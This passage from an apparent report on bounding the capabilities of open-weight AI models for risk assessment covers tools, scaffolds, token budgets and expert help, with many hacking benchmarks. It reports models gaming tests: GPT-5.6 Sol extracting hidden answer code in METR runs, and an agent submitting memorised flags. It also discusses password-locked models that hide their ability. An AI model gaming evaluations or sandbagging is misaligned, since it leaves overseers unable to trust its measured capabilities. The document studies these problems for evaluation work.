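The SWE-bench figures are now out of date. By February 2026 the best models solved 80.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, including many tests that rejected correct solutions. Every leading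 model that it checked could also reproduce some of the problems or their fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too.

Faulty tests would have lowered both the oracle and agent scores, so the true success rates in 2023 and 2024 were probably somewhat higher than the table shows. The faults are unlikely to explain why GPT-4 Turbo did so much better as an agent, since the same tests graded both settings.

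### Training with a tool changes the model

An oracle can also fail when it leaves nothing out. Outsiders may train the released model to use its new tool, and the trained model may then do better than the original would with a perfect one. Write M′ for the trained model. The amount by which the retrofit exceeds the oracle's score is

s(M′ + r) − s(M + O) = [s(M′ + r) − s(M′ + O)] + [s(M′ + O) − s(M + O)]

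The first bracket is the loss from using a real tool instead of a perfect one, so it is zero or negative. The second is the gain from training, measured with the perfect tool in both cases. The bound fails if the gain is larger than the loss. With invented scores:

| Version of the model | Real search engine | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 40 | 70 |
| After training with search | 75 | 85 |

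An assessor who gave the released model the correct passages would report an upper bound of 70. Outsiders who trained the model to search would reach 75, because training would add 15 points and an imperfect search engine would take away only 10.

This kind of training has become common. *SAGE* (2026) explains that early systems only prompted a model to use a search tool, and that later work found that further training helped. Supervised training needs complete examples of good searches, which are expensive to collect, whereas reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers, because it rewards the model for a correct final answer. According to *ORBIT* (2026), Search-R1, one of the first such systems, used versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on two sets of questions about Wikipedia. ReSearch and R1-Searcher followed a similar approach with models of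 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Since the reward depends on the final answer, training can improve any skill that helps produce it. The model may learn to write better queries, which an oracle makes unnecessary, but it may also get better at combining passages or ignoring irrelevant ones. The untrained model's score with perfect passages doesn't include those gains.

Whether perfect tools give an upper bound therefore depends on the design of the retrofit. *s3* (2025) trains a separate searcher, which selects documents and passes them to another model that writes the answer. The reward is the improvement in accuracy over giving the answering model the top search results. Training the searcher does not change the answering model, so if an outsider added such a searcher to a released model, the released model's score with perfect passages would still be an upper bound. That score would not be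 a reliable bound for a system like Search-R1, in which the same model searches and answers.

There is little evidence directly comparing a search-trained model with its untrained original when the original is given the correct passages. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B scored 83.25 per cent with the documents supplied, so training could add at most 16.75 points. The risk of underestimating a trained model is greater when the oracle score is low. GPT-4 solved 3.40 per cent of SWE-bench tasks when given the right lines of code, so training and better software could add up to 96.60 points.

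Training a model to use tools also takes little computing compared with building the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed a range of ways to improve trained models and estimated that most needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training. In one case, Toolformer, researchers taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools with about 0.1 per cent of the computing used to train it originally. The model then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates.

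As with stacked retrofits, the remedy is to combine the two: train the released model with a real tool on harmless tasks, then give the trained version the perfect tool. In the invented example, this gives 85, above the retrofit's 75. OpenAI's gpt-oss study included training with web browsing, so OpenAI could have given the trained version perfect passages. As with any simulated attack, the training has to be at least as good as what outsiders would do.

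Small choices in training can affect the outcome. *Search-R1* (2025) compared versions that received one, three or five passages per search. All three improved similarly, but the version with five passages learned fastest at first, then became less stable, and its reward fell. The researchers suspect this happened because the extra passages were often irrelevant. An assessor should therefore try several settings and keep the best result.

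For a model as large as GLM-5.2, the assessor may not be able to afford this training. They could instead train a smaller model from the same family, measure how much its score with perfect passages improves, and add that gain to the larger model's oracle score. This estimate could be too low, because Davidson and colleagues found that many such improvements work only once a model is large enough.

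## Testing with generous scaffolds and large budgets

A generous scaffold improves all the software around the released model, while an oracle tool supplies one missing part. Outsiders can change scaffolds without modifying the weights, so these upgrades are among the easiest to make and the hardest to forecast.

### The parts of a scaffold

The software around an agent usually has five parts:

- a prompt that describes the situation and the actions open to the model
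- tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser
- memory, meaning the rules for how much of its earlier work the model still sees
- a number of attempts, either within one long run or as separate runs
- a selector that picks the best of several actions or answers.

Memory matters most in runs long enough to outgrow the context window. The scaffold can then drop the oldest text or have the model summarise it, which is called compaction.

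A selector is easy to build when the task itself shows whether an attempt succeeded. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag, and finding the right string confirms success. Many other tasks have no such check. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as a success if any answer was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some of them. Counting any right answer in effect gives the model a perfect selector, which is appropriate for an upper bound.

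A generous test gives the model more tokens, attempts and engineering than the expected attacker will have. Tokens and attempts are often cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents up to 50 million tokens per run on hacking exercises. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that average, an attacker could buy about 100 runs for $1,000, so a test with five runs per task is not generous.

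### Why a scaffold gives only a lower bound

Write s(M, d, b) for the score of the released model M with a scaffold of design d and a budget of b tokens. If the assessor uses design d₀ and budget b₀, then

s(M, d₀, b₀) ≤ max s(M, d, b)

where the maximum runs over every design and budget that outsiders might use. The assessor's own scaffold is one of those retrofits, so its score, like that of a simulated attack, is only a lower bound unless the assessor out-resources everyone for whom the test stands in.

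If a run counts as a success from the moment it succeeds, and the agent works the same way whatever its token limit, an assessor can show that extra tokens cannot lower the score. A test at 100 million tokens therefore covers every attacker who uses the same agent design with fewer tokens.

Scaffold designs are much harder to compare, because more engineering hours do not guarantee a better scaffold. A small group may find a simple change that a large team missed. When testing for a specific attacker, such as a criminal gang that relies on public software, the assessor can collect the same software and improve on it, but cannot collect scaffolds that people will publish next year. AISI lists the release of new agent frameworks by third parties as a reason to test a model again, but retesting comes too late for a model whose weights are already public.

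### METR's experiment of March 2024

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure how much a finished model gains from extra work on the agent built around it. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and question answering, none of which it had used to develop its agents. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task.

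METR began with the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. It solved 5 per cent of the tasks in METR's simplest scaffold, which provided only a command line and Python. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 per cent with the same tools. The gain from OpenAI's training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

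METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose one of eight actions that the June model proposed at every step. This version solved 38 per cent.

The last gain of eight points was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, so if the errors were independent, the results would fit any gain from roughly zero to 16 points. Two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. (ReAct is a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result.) An assessor who had downloaded one of these popular agents to test GPT-4 would have underestimated the model.

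METR took this as tentative evidence that a model already well trained for agent work is hard to improve dramatically, but it expected "substantial headroom to remain". It had left obvious techniques untried, and it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, a restriction that people with a model's open weights don't face. Its tasks were also mostly harmless, and OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 more for such tasks than for dangerous ones, where easy gains may remain.

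Some of METR's choices may have made the gains look too large. It picked tasks on which its agents were likely to differ, and it spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt. Davidson and colleagues convert such gains into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

### Larger effects in later tests

Published scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level, show how far such scores can fall short of what models can do. Its developers reported that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 out of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a Palisade Research study, then reported solving 81 out of 85 (95 per cent) with a fairly simple scaffold and up to five attempts per task.

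Those results came from different models and different numbers of tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks that it judged unsolvable or that needed vision or missing internet resources. If all of EnIGMA's successes were among the remaining 85, its score would be 85 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 23 points to 10. A comparison within Palisade's study is fairer. With the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 50 per cent in ten. With Palisade's scaffold, and no help from a stronger model, it solved 92 per cent in five attempts.

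In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve an open-weight model. They took a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and measured five kinds of improvement: more attempts, longer runs, and changes to the prompt, the workflow and the weights. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, eight hours of computing on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, raised the success rate from 58 per cent with a single attempt to above 81 per cent with several.

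#### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The model's reasoning setting also differed between those two scores, so the table compares the harnesses at the same settings, in per cent.

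| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. It also cost less, at about $19,000 for its best run compared with $26,000 for the standard harness's.

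OpenAI had reported the same weakness two months earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. An outsider running an open-weight model can see its reasoning and build both features without the developer's help.

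ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare developers fairly, not to find a model's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, to scores from two different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8.

#### Evidence that better scaffolds add little

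METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with the commercial ones Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples, effectively a tie. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent.

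Yet the same Opus 4.5 scored much higher with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A Princeton leaderboard lists 33.33 per cent with a general-purpose agent and 42.22 per cent with CORE-Agent on its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and 77.78 per cent on its page *Claude Code*. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's maintainers also corrected a few grading errors by hand, which widened Claude Code's lead, and declared the benchmark solved.

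The gain from a better scaffold may depend on what the weaker one withheld, which would help reconcile these results. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning, and InterCode's original scaffold stopped after ten actions and cut each command's output to 500 characters, whereas METR compared scaffolds that were already competent. If this explanation is right, the main danger is a defect in the assessor's own scaffold, and running a second scaffold of a different design is a cheap way to look for one. In METR's tests, Opus 4.5 did better with a ReAct loop and GPT-5 with a more complicated scaffold, so the assessor should test more than one design and take each model's best score.

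### Running the test

The assessor first divides the tasks into a development set and a test set of similar difficulty. Wei and colleagues split 90 InterCode tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing. The assessor then improves the scaffold using only the development tasks, freezes the design, and runs it on the test tasks.

Guidance from METR (2024) distinguishes spurious failures, such as a tool crashing for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, from real bottlenecks, which are weaknesses in the agent itself. The assessor can repair spurious failures even during the test, by patching the run, rerunning it or counting it as a success. The assessor should try in good faith to fix real bottlenecks on the development tasks, but should not fix any that first appear in the test.

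Keeping the development and test sets separate shows whether improvements carry over to new tasks. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks and reported its score on the same benchmark, without describing a separate development set. Some of its 95 per cent score may therefore reflect fixes that work only on those exercises.

For an upper bound, though, the score on unseen tasks can be too low, because an attacker who spends a month on one target can tune the scaffold to it. Wei and colleagues assume that attackers do this by copying the target's environment and practising on the copy. The assessor should also report the development score, which may be closer to what a patient attacker would reach.

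The number of attempts a model gets in testing should match the number an attacker could make in practice. The usual measure is pass@k, the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. It suits tasks that an attacker can repeat without consequences, such as analysing a program on their own computer. Where a failed attempt locks an account or alerts a defender, pass@k is only a loose upper bound, and Wei and colleagues use the single-attempt score. OpenAI also allowed repeated attempts in its gpt-oss study.

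Telling the model whether each answer was right is generous too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Real users often don't get this feedback on factual questions, but a hacker usually knows at once whether an intrusion worked.

### The budget curve and the stopping rule

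A budget curve shows the proportion of runs that succeed within b tokens. The assessor can draw the curve from only one set of runs, at the largest budget, if the scaffold records when each run succeeded. This works best if the agents don't know their budget, as in METR's 2024 experiment. An agent that knows its budget may rush to submit something just before it runs out, which would produce a sudden rise at the end of the curve.

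McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off by its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

B is the largest budget tested, and y(b) is the score in per cent at b tokens. g is the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a value below 1 as a plateau. If a score rises from 40 to 43 per cent between 5 and 10 million tokens, g is about 10 and the curve is still rising.

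The rule is very sensitive to small differences in the number of successes. With 100 tasks run five times each, one extra success adds 0.2 points, which gives a g of about 0.7, and two extra successes give about 1.3. Whether the curve counts as flat therefore depends on a single run out of 500, so an assessor should want it to stay flat over more than one doubling.

The table shows McFadyen and colleagues' results with budgets well above those in published evaluations. The gains are averages over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. On the first two benchmarks, gains varied widely between models.

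| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Still rising at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some models |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Some models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
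| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

All ten models that AISI tested on its hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. The models solved about 8 per cent of the exercises only in runs of between 10 and 50 million tokens.

The right budget depends mainly on how long the task is. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that most concern assessors. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

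This requirement is expensive for long tasks. If a billion tokens cost 20 times as much as AISI's most expensive run of up to 50 million tokens, one run would cost up to about $1,200. Testing 100 tasks with five runs each would cost up to about $600,000, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

AISI and Irregular, a security company that worked with it, suggest another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. That makes sense for estimating what most attackers would pay, but an upper bound also has to include successes at larger budgets.

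An assessor whose budget runs out before scores plateau may extrapolate. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points on its hacking exercises. If a doubling adds 4 points, five more doublings, from 50 million to 1.6 billion tokens, would add about 20 points. This forecast could be wrong, because the curve could flatten or a better scaffold could steepen it.

Assessors also need a rule for when to stop improving the scaffold. Wei and colleagues advise raising the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, and showing that it has. The same approach works for engineering effort. The assessor can plot the development score against weeks of work, as Palisade did. If the score is still rising at the deadline, the elicitation is unfinished.

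### How failure shows

The clearest sign that a score is only a lower bound is that it is still rising at the largest budget. AISI estimates that the longest hacking tasks current frontier models complete 80 per cent of the time are about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours long with 50 million.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can flatten because of a limit on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of memory, rather than because the model has reached the best it can do. In METR's 2026 comparison, the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR reran the test with 32 million. The estimate barely changed. That rules out a shortage of tokens but not a fault in the scaffold, which would hold the score down at any budget.

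To find such faults, someone has to read the records of failed runs. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests depend on a lot of software, and a bug in any of it can make a task unsolvable. METR found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Each such error lowers the highest score a model can reach without leaving a visible sign in the curve.

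Scores can also be too high. Palisade's agent sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other exercises, which suggests that some of the answers were in the model's training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without doing the work, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks may have been easy. For an assessor trying to rule out a capability, an overestimate is the safer error, but it can make a harmless model look dangerous.

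Success by cheating creates more uncertainty. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated such runs:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure
- 71 hours if METR left those runs out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours
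- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure may be too low for an upper bound, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The highest figure is cautious but probably useless for a decision. It is better to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so the assessor should also try clearer instructions. In a hacking test, the assessor should keep the cheating runs and have a specialist examine them, because breaking into the test software may itself demonstrate the skill being tested.

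## Letting experts help the model

Even the best scaffold contains only engineering that someone has already done. To allow for later engineering, an assessor can have people help the released model as it works. They can repair failures that a little more engineering would fix, give hints, or complete parts of the task, and specialists can run the model themselves. Someone who only operates a tool has a narrower role, because they don't advise or correct the model.

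An expert can stand in for several retrofits at once, for example by describing a photograph, finding a paper and remembering a figure from three hours earlier, so the assessor doesn't have to predict which retrofit will come first. But the result depends on the expert's skill and how much of the work they do.

### Repairing failures

METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 aim to estimate the score a model could reach with a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluators to do all of that work. They have five main steps:

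1. The evaluators train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. If they have several versions, they use the one that scores highest.
2. They run the development tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds.
3. They repair every spurious failure and work on the others. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.
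4. They run the test tasks and repair only the failures that the rules allow.
5. They write a report that explains every run with less than full marks, and make two declarations.

The table gives one of METR's examples for each kind of failure.

| Kind | Example | What the evaluators may do during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug in the agent's code cuts off the task instructions | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count a success |
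| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it |
| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Patch it, or leave whatever remains after a fix on the development tasks |

A failure is spurious if a small fix would work on almost any task. METR identifies many of these by asking whether an attentive person without special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake. Refusals also count as spurious. A failure is a trade-off if it is easy to fix on one task but the fix might do damage elsewhere. For example, an agent told to check less may start to miss errors. Evaluators should decide during development whether they will patch a given trade-off in the test.

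In the first declaration, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. In the second, they state that any safety margin they used is large enough. The first declaration falls short of dominance because it only covers known approaches that would predictably give a large gain. METR notes that another team might try 100 strategies and find such a gain within a week, and it does not ask the evaluators to rule this out. Once the weights are public, many teams can make that attempt.

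METR also guards against evaluators who want a low score. Removing or rerunning faulty runs should not lower the score, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming. It suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, the locked model should get the same final score as it would without the lock.

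METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct in practice. METR wrote on its resources page that it hoped a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month. It warned that the result could be too low if fixable weaknesses never show up as specific failures, and too high if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

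### Real failures that a retrofit would fix

METR's categories depend on how easily ordinary elicitation can fix a failure, which causes a problem for retrofits. For example, METR counts it as a real failure when an agent on a long task cannot compress everything it needs into its context window. Evaluators must leave this failure uncorrected in the test, but an outsider could eliminate it by extending the window. METR treats a similar case as a trade-off, where the agent runs out of context because its software does not shorten or delegate enough of the work.

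Missing facts raise the same difficulty. METR counts a failure as real when the model lacks a fact that matters only for one task, but a search tool might supply it.

Suppose that 38 of 100 test runs succeed, 12 fail for spurious reasons, 10 fail because of trade-offs and 40 are real failures, 15 of them because the agent could not fit its notes into the context window. If repaired runs count as successes, repairing the spurious failures under METR's rules gives a score of 50. The score rises to 60 if the evaluators also patch the trade-offs, and to 75 if they repair the 15 context failures as well. With a threshold of 70, the decision depends on whether they make that last repair.

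An assessor of an open-weight model should therefore add a step to METR's procedure and ask whether any plausible retrofit would have prevented each failure. If so, the assessor should repair the failure and report the score with and without these repairs. Counting all 15 runs as successes is generous, because some would have failed later for another reason. It is more accurate to have an expert restore the information the agent lost and let the run continue.

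### Hints and sub-steps

With hints, the assessor decides in advance what help to give, so every model receives the same amount. OpenAI used hints this way when it tested gpt-oss on simulated networks.

For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 professional-level hacking exercises from four competitions and divided them into sub-steps. One exercise involves a login page protected by one-time passwords. The model has to answer four questions before it looks for the flag: which file contains the account credentials, which file contains the flaw, which operator causes it, and what type of value gets past the check. The questions are hints because they reveal that a flaw exists and roughly what form it takes.

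Each model attempted every exercise with and without the sub-steps. The table shows the percentage of exercises in which it found the flag, for five of the eight models.

| Model | Without sub-steps | With sub-steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Across all eight models, the sub-steps raised four scores and lowered three. One exercise is worth 2.5 points, so most of these differences come from one or two exercises in a single attempt and may be luck. But the sub-steps also restricted how a model could use its actions. It had five for each question, including the last one, instead of 15 to use freely in finding the flag. A model that needed ten actions after finding the flaw could succeed only if it started on the later work while answering the earlier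 questions.

Help therefore gives an upper bound only if the model also keeps everything it had without help. The assessor should give the helped model at least as many actions for the final step as the unhelped model had, and count an exercise as solved if the model solves it with or without help.

More attempts and better tools made the help more useful. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts and a fuller terminal, it solved 20.0 per cent of the exercises without sub-steps and 27.5 per cent with them. The hardest exercise it solved without sub-steps had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, and the hardest it solved with them had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes.

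A successor, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), varies how much information the agent receives. It includes 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. At the lowest level, the agent receives only an address. The next level adds the vulnerable pages of a web application, or a map of the network. The highest level adds the type of each web vulnerability, or known flaws and other hints for the network. GPT-5.5 running in Codex solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks with the least information and 33.0 per cent with more concrete hints. Its score on the networks rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent.

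An assessor can match these levels to retrofits. For example, a list of vulnerable pages is roughly what a perfect scanning tool would return, so the model's score when given that list is a reasonable upper bound for an agent with a better scanner. The score at the highest level is a looser bound because the model also gets help with the diagnosis.

### Counting how much help a model needs

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried to use the amount of help a model would need to complete a task as a measure of how far it was from doing so alone. Google DeepMind's Mary Phuong explains in *Dangerous Capability Evals* that a benchmark gives only a yes or no, whereas the amount of help should change fairly smoothly. The company could then plot that amount over time and predict when a model would cross a threshold.

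The method starts by dividing a task into milestones. Testers run the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each one, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If an agent passes the first of three milestones in five out of ten runs, the second in two out of ten and the third in one out of ten, then P, its estimated chance of completing the whole task, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Ten runs of the whole task would probably all fail and give much less information.

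When the agent makes no progress on a milestone, the model repeatedly proposes N possible next steps and an expert picks the best one. If that also fails, the testers write a human solution and measure the probability the model assigns to it. They express the total help in bits, where a probability P corresponds to −log₂ P bits. A 1 per cent chance is about 6.6 bits, and each further bit halves the chance of success without help.

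This estimates the model's unaided performance, not an upper bound. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks. They attribute this to the method's restrictive assumptions. For example, it assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in a fixed order, while a real agent may find a shortcut.

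The expert's choices led to worse underestimates on every task. Højmark and colleagues trace this to the factor by which the method discounts those choices. Such a discount can be too large. Suppose an expert picks one of eight options at each of ten steps, and the method counts three bits for each choice. The total is 30 bits, which implies a chance of about one in a billion. If four of the eight options would have worked at every step, the agent needed only one bit per step, and its real chance was about one in a thousand.

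For an upper bound, the assessor should ignore the discount and check whether the model finished the task with the expert choosing. If it failed, a program that picks among eight options will probably fail too, as long as the expert judges the options better than the program does, but a program that picks among 100 options might still succeed. Anyone can try the method with the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of ten of DeepMind's tasks, such as setting up an email account or a Bitcoin wallet.

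The milestone results also depend on how many attempts an outsider will make and the consequences of each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examined one of DeepMind's four-milestone tasks, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every milestone. DeepMind had put the chance of completing the task in a single try below one in 2,700, equivalent to at least 11.4 bits.

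Write B for the number of attempts at single milestones, and p for the chance of passing each of the k milestones. When p is very small, the chance of completing the task is about

B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(B × p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stays below 1 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence. They proved that the number is at least 169 if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. Scaffolds commonly save progress, so a retrofit could remove most of the reassurance these results give. The calculation also assumes that the prepared states resemble those an agent would reach by itself, which the test does not check.

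### Specialists who run the model

In the third form of help, a specialist works with the model and may intervene at any point. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents that use professional software, describes two ways to organise this. The expert can watch the agent, take over when it makes a serious mistake, and then hand back control. Or the agent can ask for help through a special command and give its reason. An agent that does not notice its own mistake will not ask for help, so an assessor who wants an upper bound should allow both.

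The assessor should record how much the specialist does. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, uses two measures for this. The rescue rate is the share of tasks the agent failed alone that were completed once a person joined in, and the human share is the proportion of all steps taken by the person. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks alone and the specialist rescues 24 of the other 60, the rescue rate is 40 per cent and the combined score is 64. A rescue is evidence that the model was close to succeeding if the specialist took one step in 50, but if the specialist took 30 of the 50, it mainly shows that the specialist can do the task.

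The test therefore needs a third condition, in which the specialists work without the model but with the same tools and time. If they score 60 alone and 64 with the model, the bound of 64 mostly measures the specialists' own ability.

### When the help exceeds a retrofit

Expert help is most convincing as an upper bound when it includes what the retrofit would supply and is available whenever the model needs it. Suppose an agent looking for a bug in a large program has lost track of a value defined in another file. A longer context window might let the agent find the value again. An expert who knows the program can provide more than that, by telling the agent both the value and that it matters. In the same run, the expert could also stand in for a better search tool or better memory.

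As with a perfect tool, the bound does not cover training that improves the model itself, unless the expert's advice also makes up for the lack of that training. An expert who corrects the model's reasoning at every step would probably make up for it, but one who only answers questions about the program would not.

### When the help falls short

The expert has to know both the subject and how the model goes wrong. An expert who knows only the subject may accept a plausible error, give up on the model too early or phrase requests badly.

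*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new challenges. Participants who knew little about such contests but had often used AI on security problems achieved competitive scores. Those with intermediate knowledge of the subject but little AI experience solved few challenges. This evidence is suggestive at best, because participants reported their own expertise and only three rated as experts.

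Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same contest's challenges. The best one earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points for $96.32 in model fees, which would have put it second among the human teams. Poor prompts and missing context held the participants back more than the AI's reasoning did. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, while the participants could choose among several models, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap. Still, people working with a model can score lower than the model alone. The assessor should report the higher score, and pair each subject specialist with someone who knows the model well.

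Assessors also need enough time with the model. In 2024 METR had access to OpenAI's o1 models for about ten days, much less than the month its resources page had envisaged. It reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities, because the models reasoned and planned well, small changes to the scaffold raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. An assessor in that position should ask the developer to postpone the release, or report that the test found no ceiling.

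The third weakness concerns abilities that come from many fast attempts. Suppose outsiders can make n attempts that each succeed with probability p, while the assessor can afford m attempts with expert help that each succeed with probability q. If the attempts are independent, the helped score is a bound only when

(1 − q)ᵐ ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ

If expert help raises the success rate per attempt from 3 to 30 per cent, two helped attempts have a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, while 200 unaided attempts have a 99.8 per cent chance. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* shows the effect of repeated attempts on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, working unaided, solved 27 per cent of them in one attempt and 49 per cent at least once in 16 attempts. Where outsiders can easily check answers, the assessor should therefore combine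 expert help with a large number of automatic attempts, for instance by giving every run advice written by experts.

### When the bound is loose

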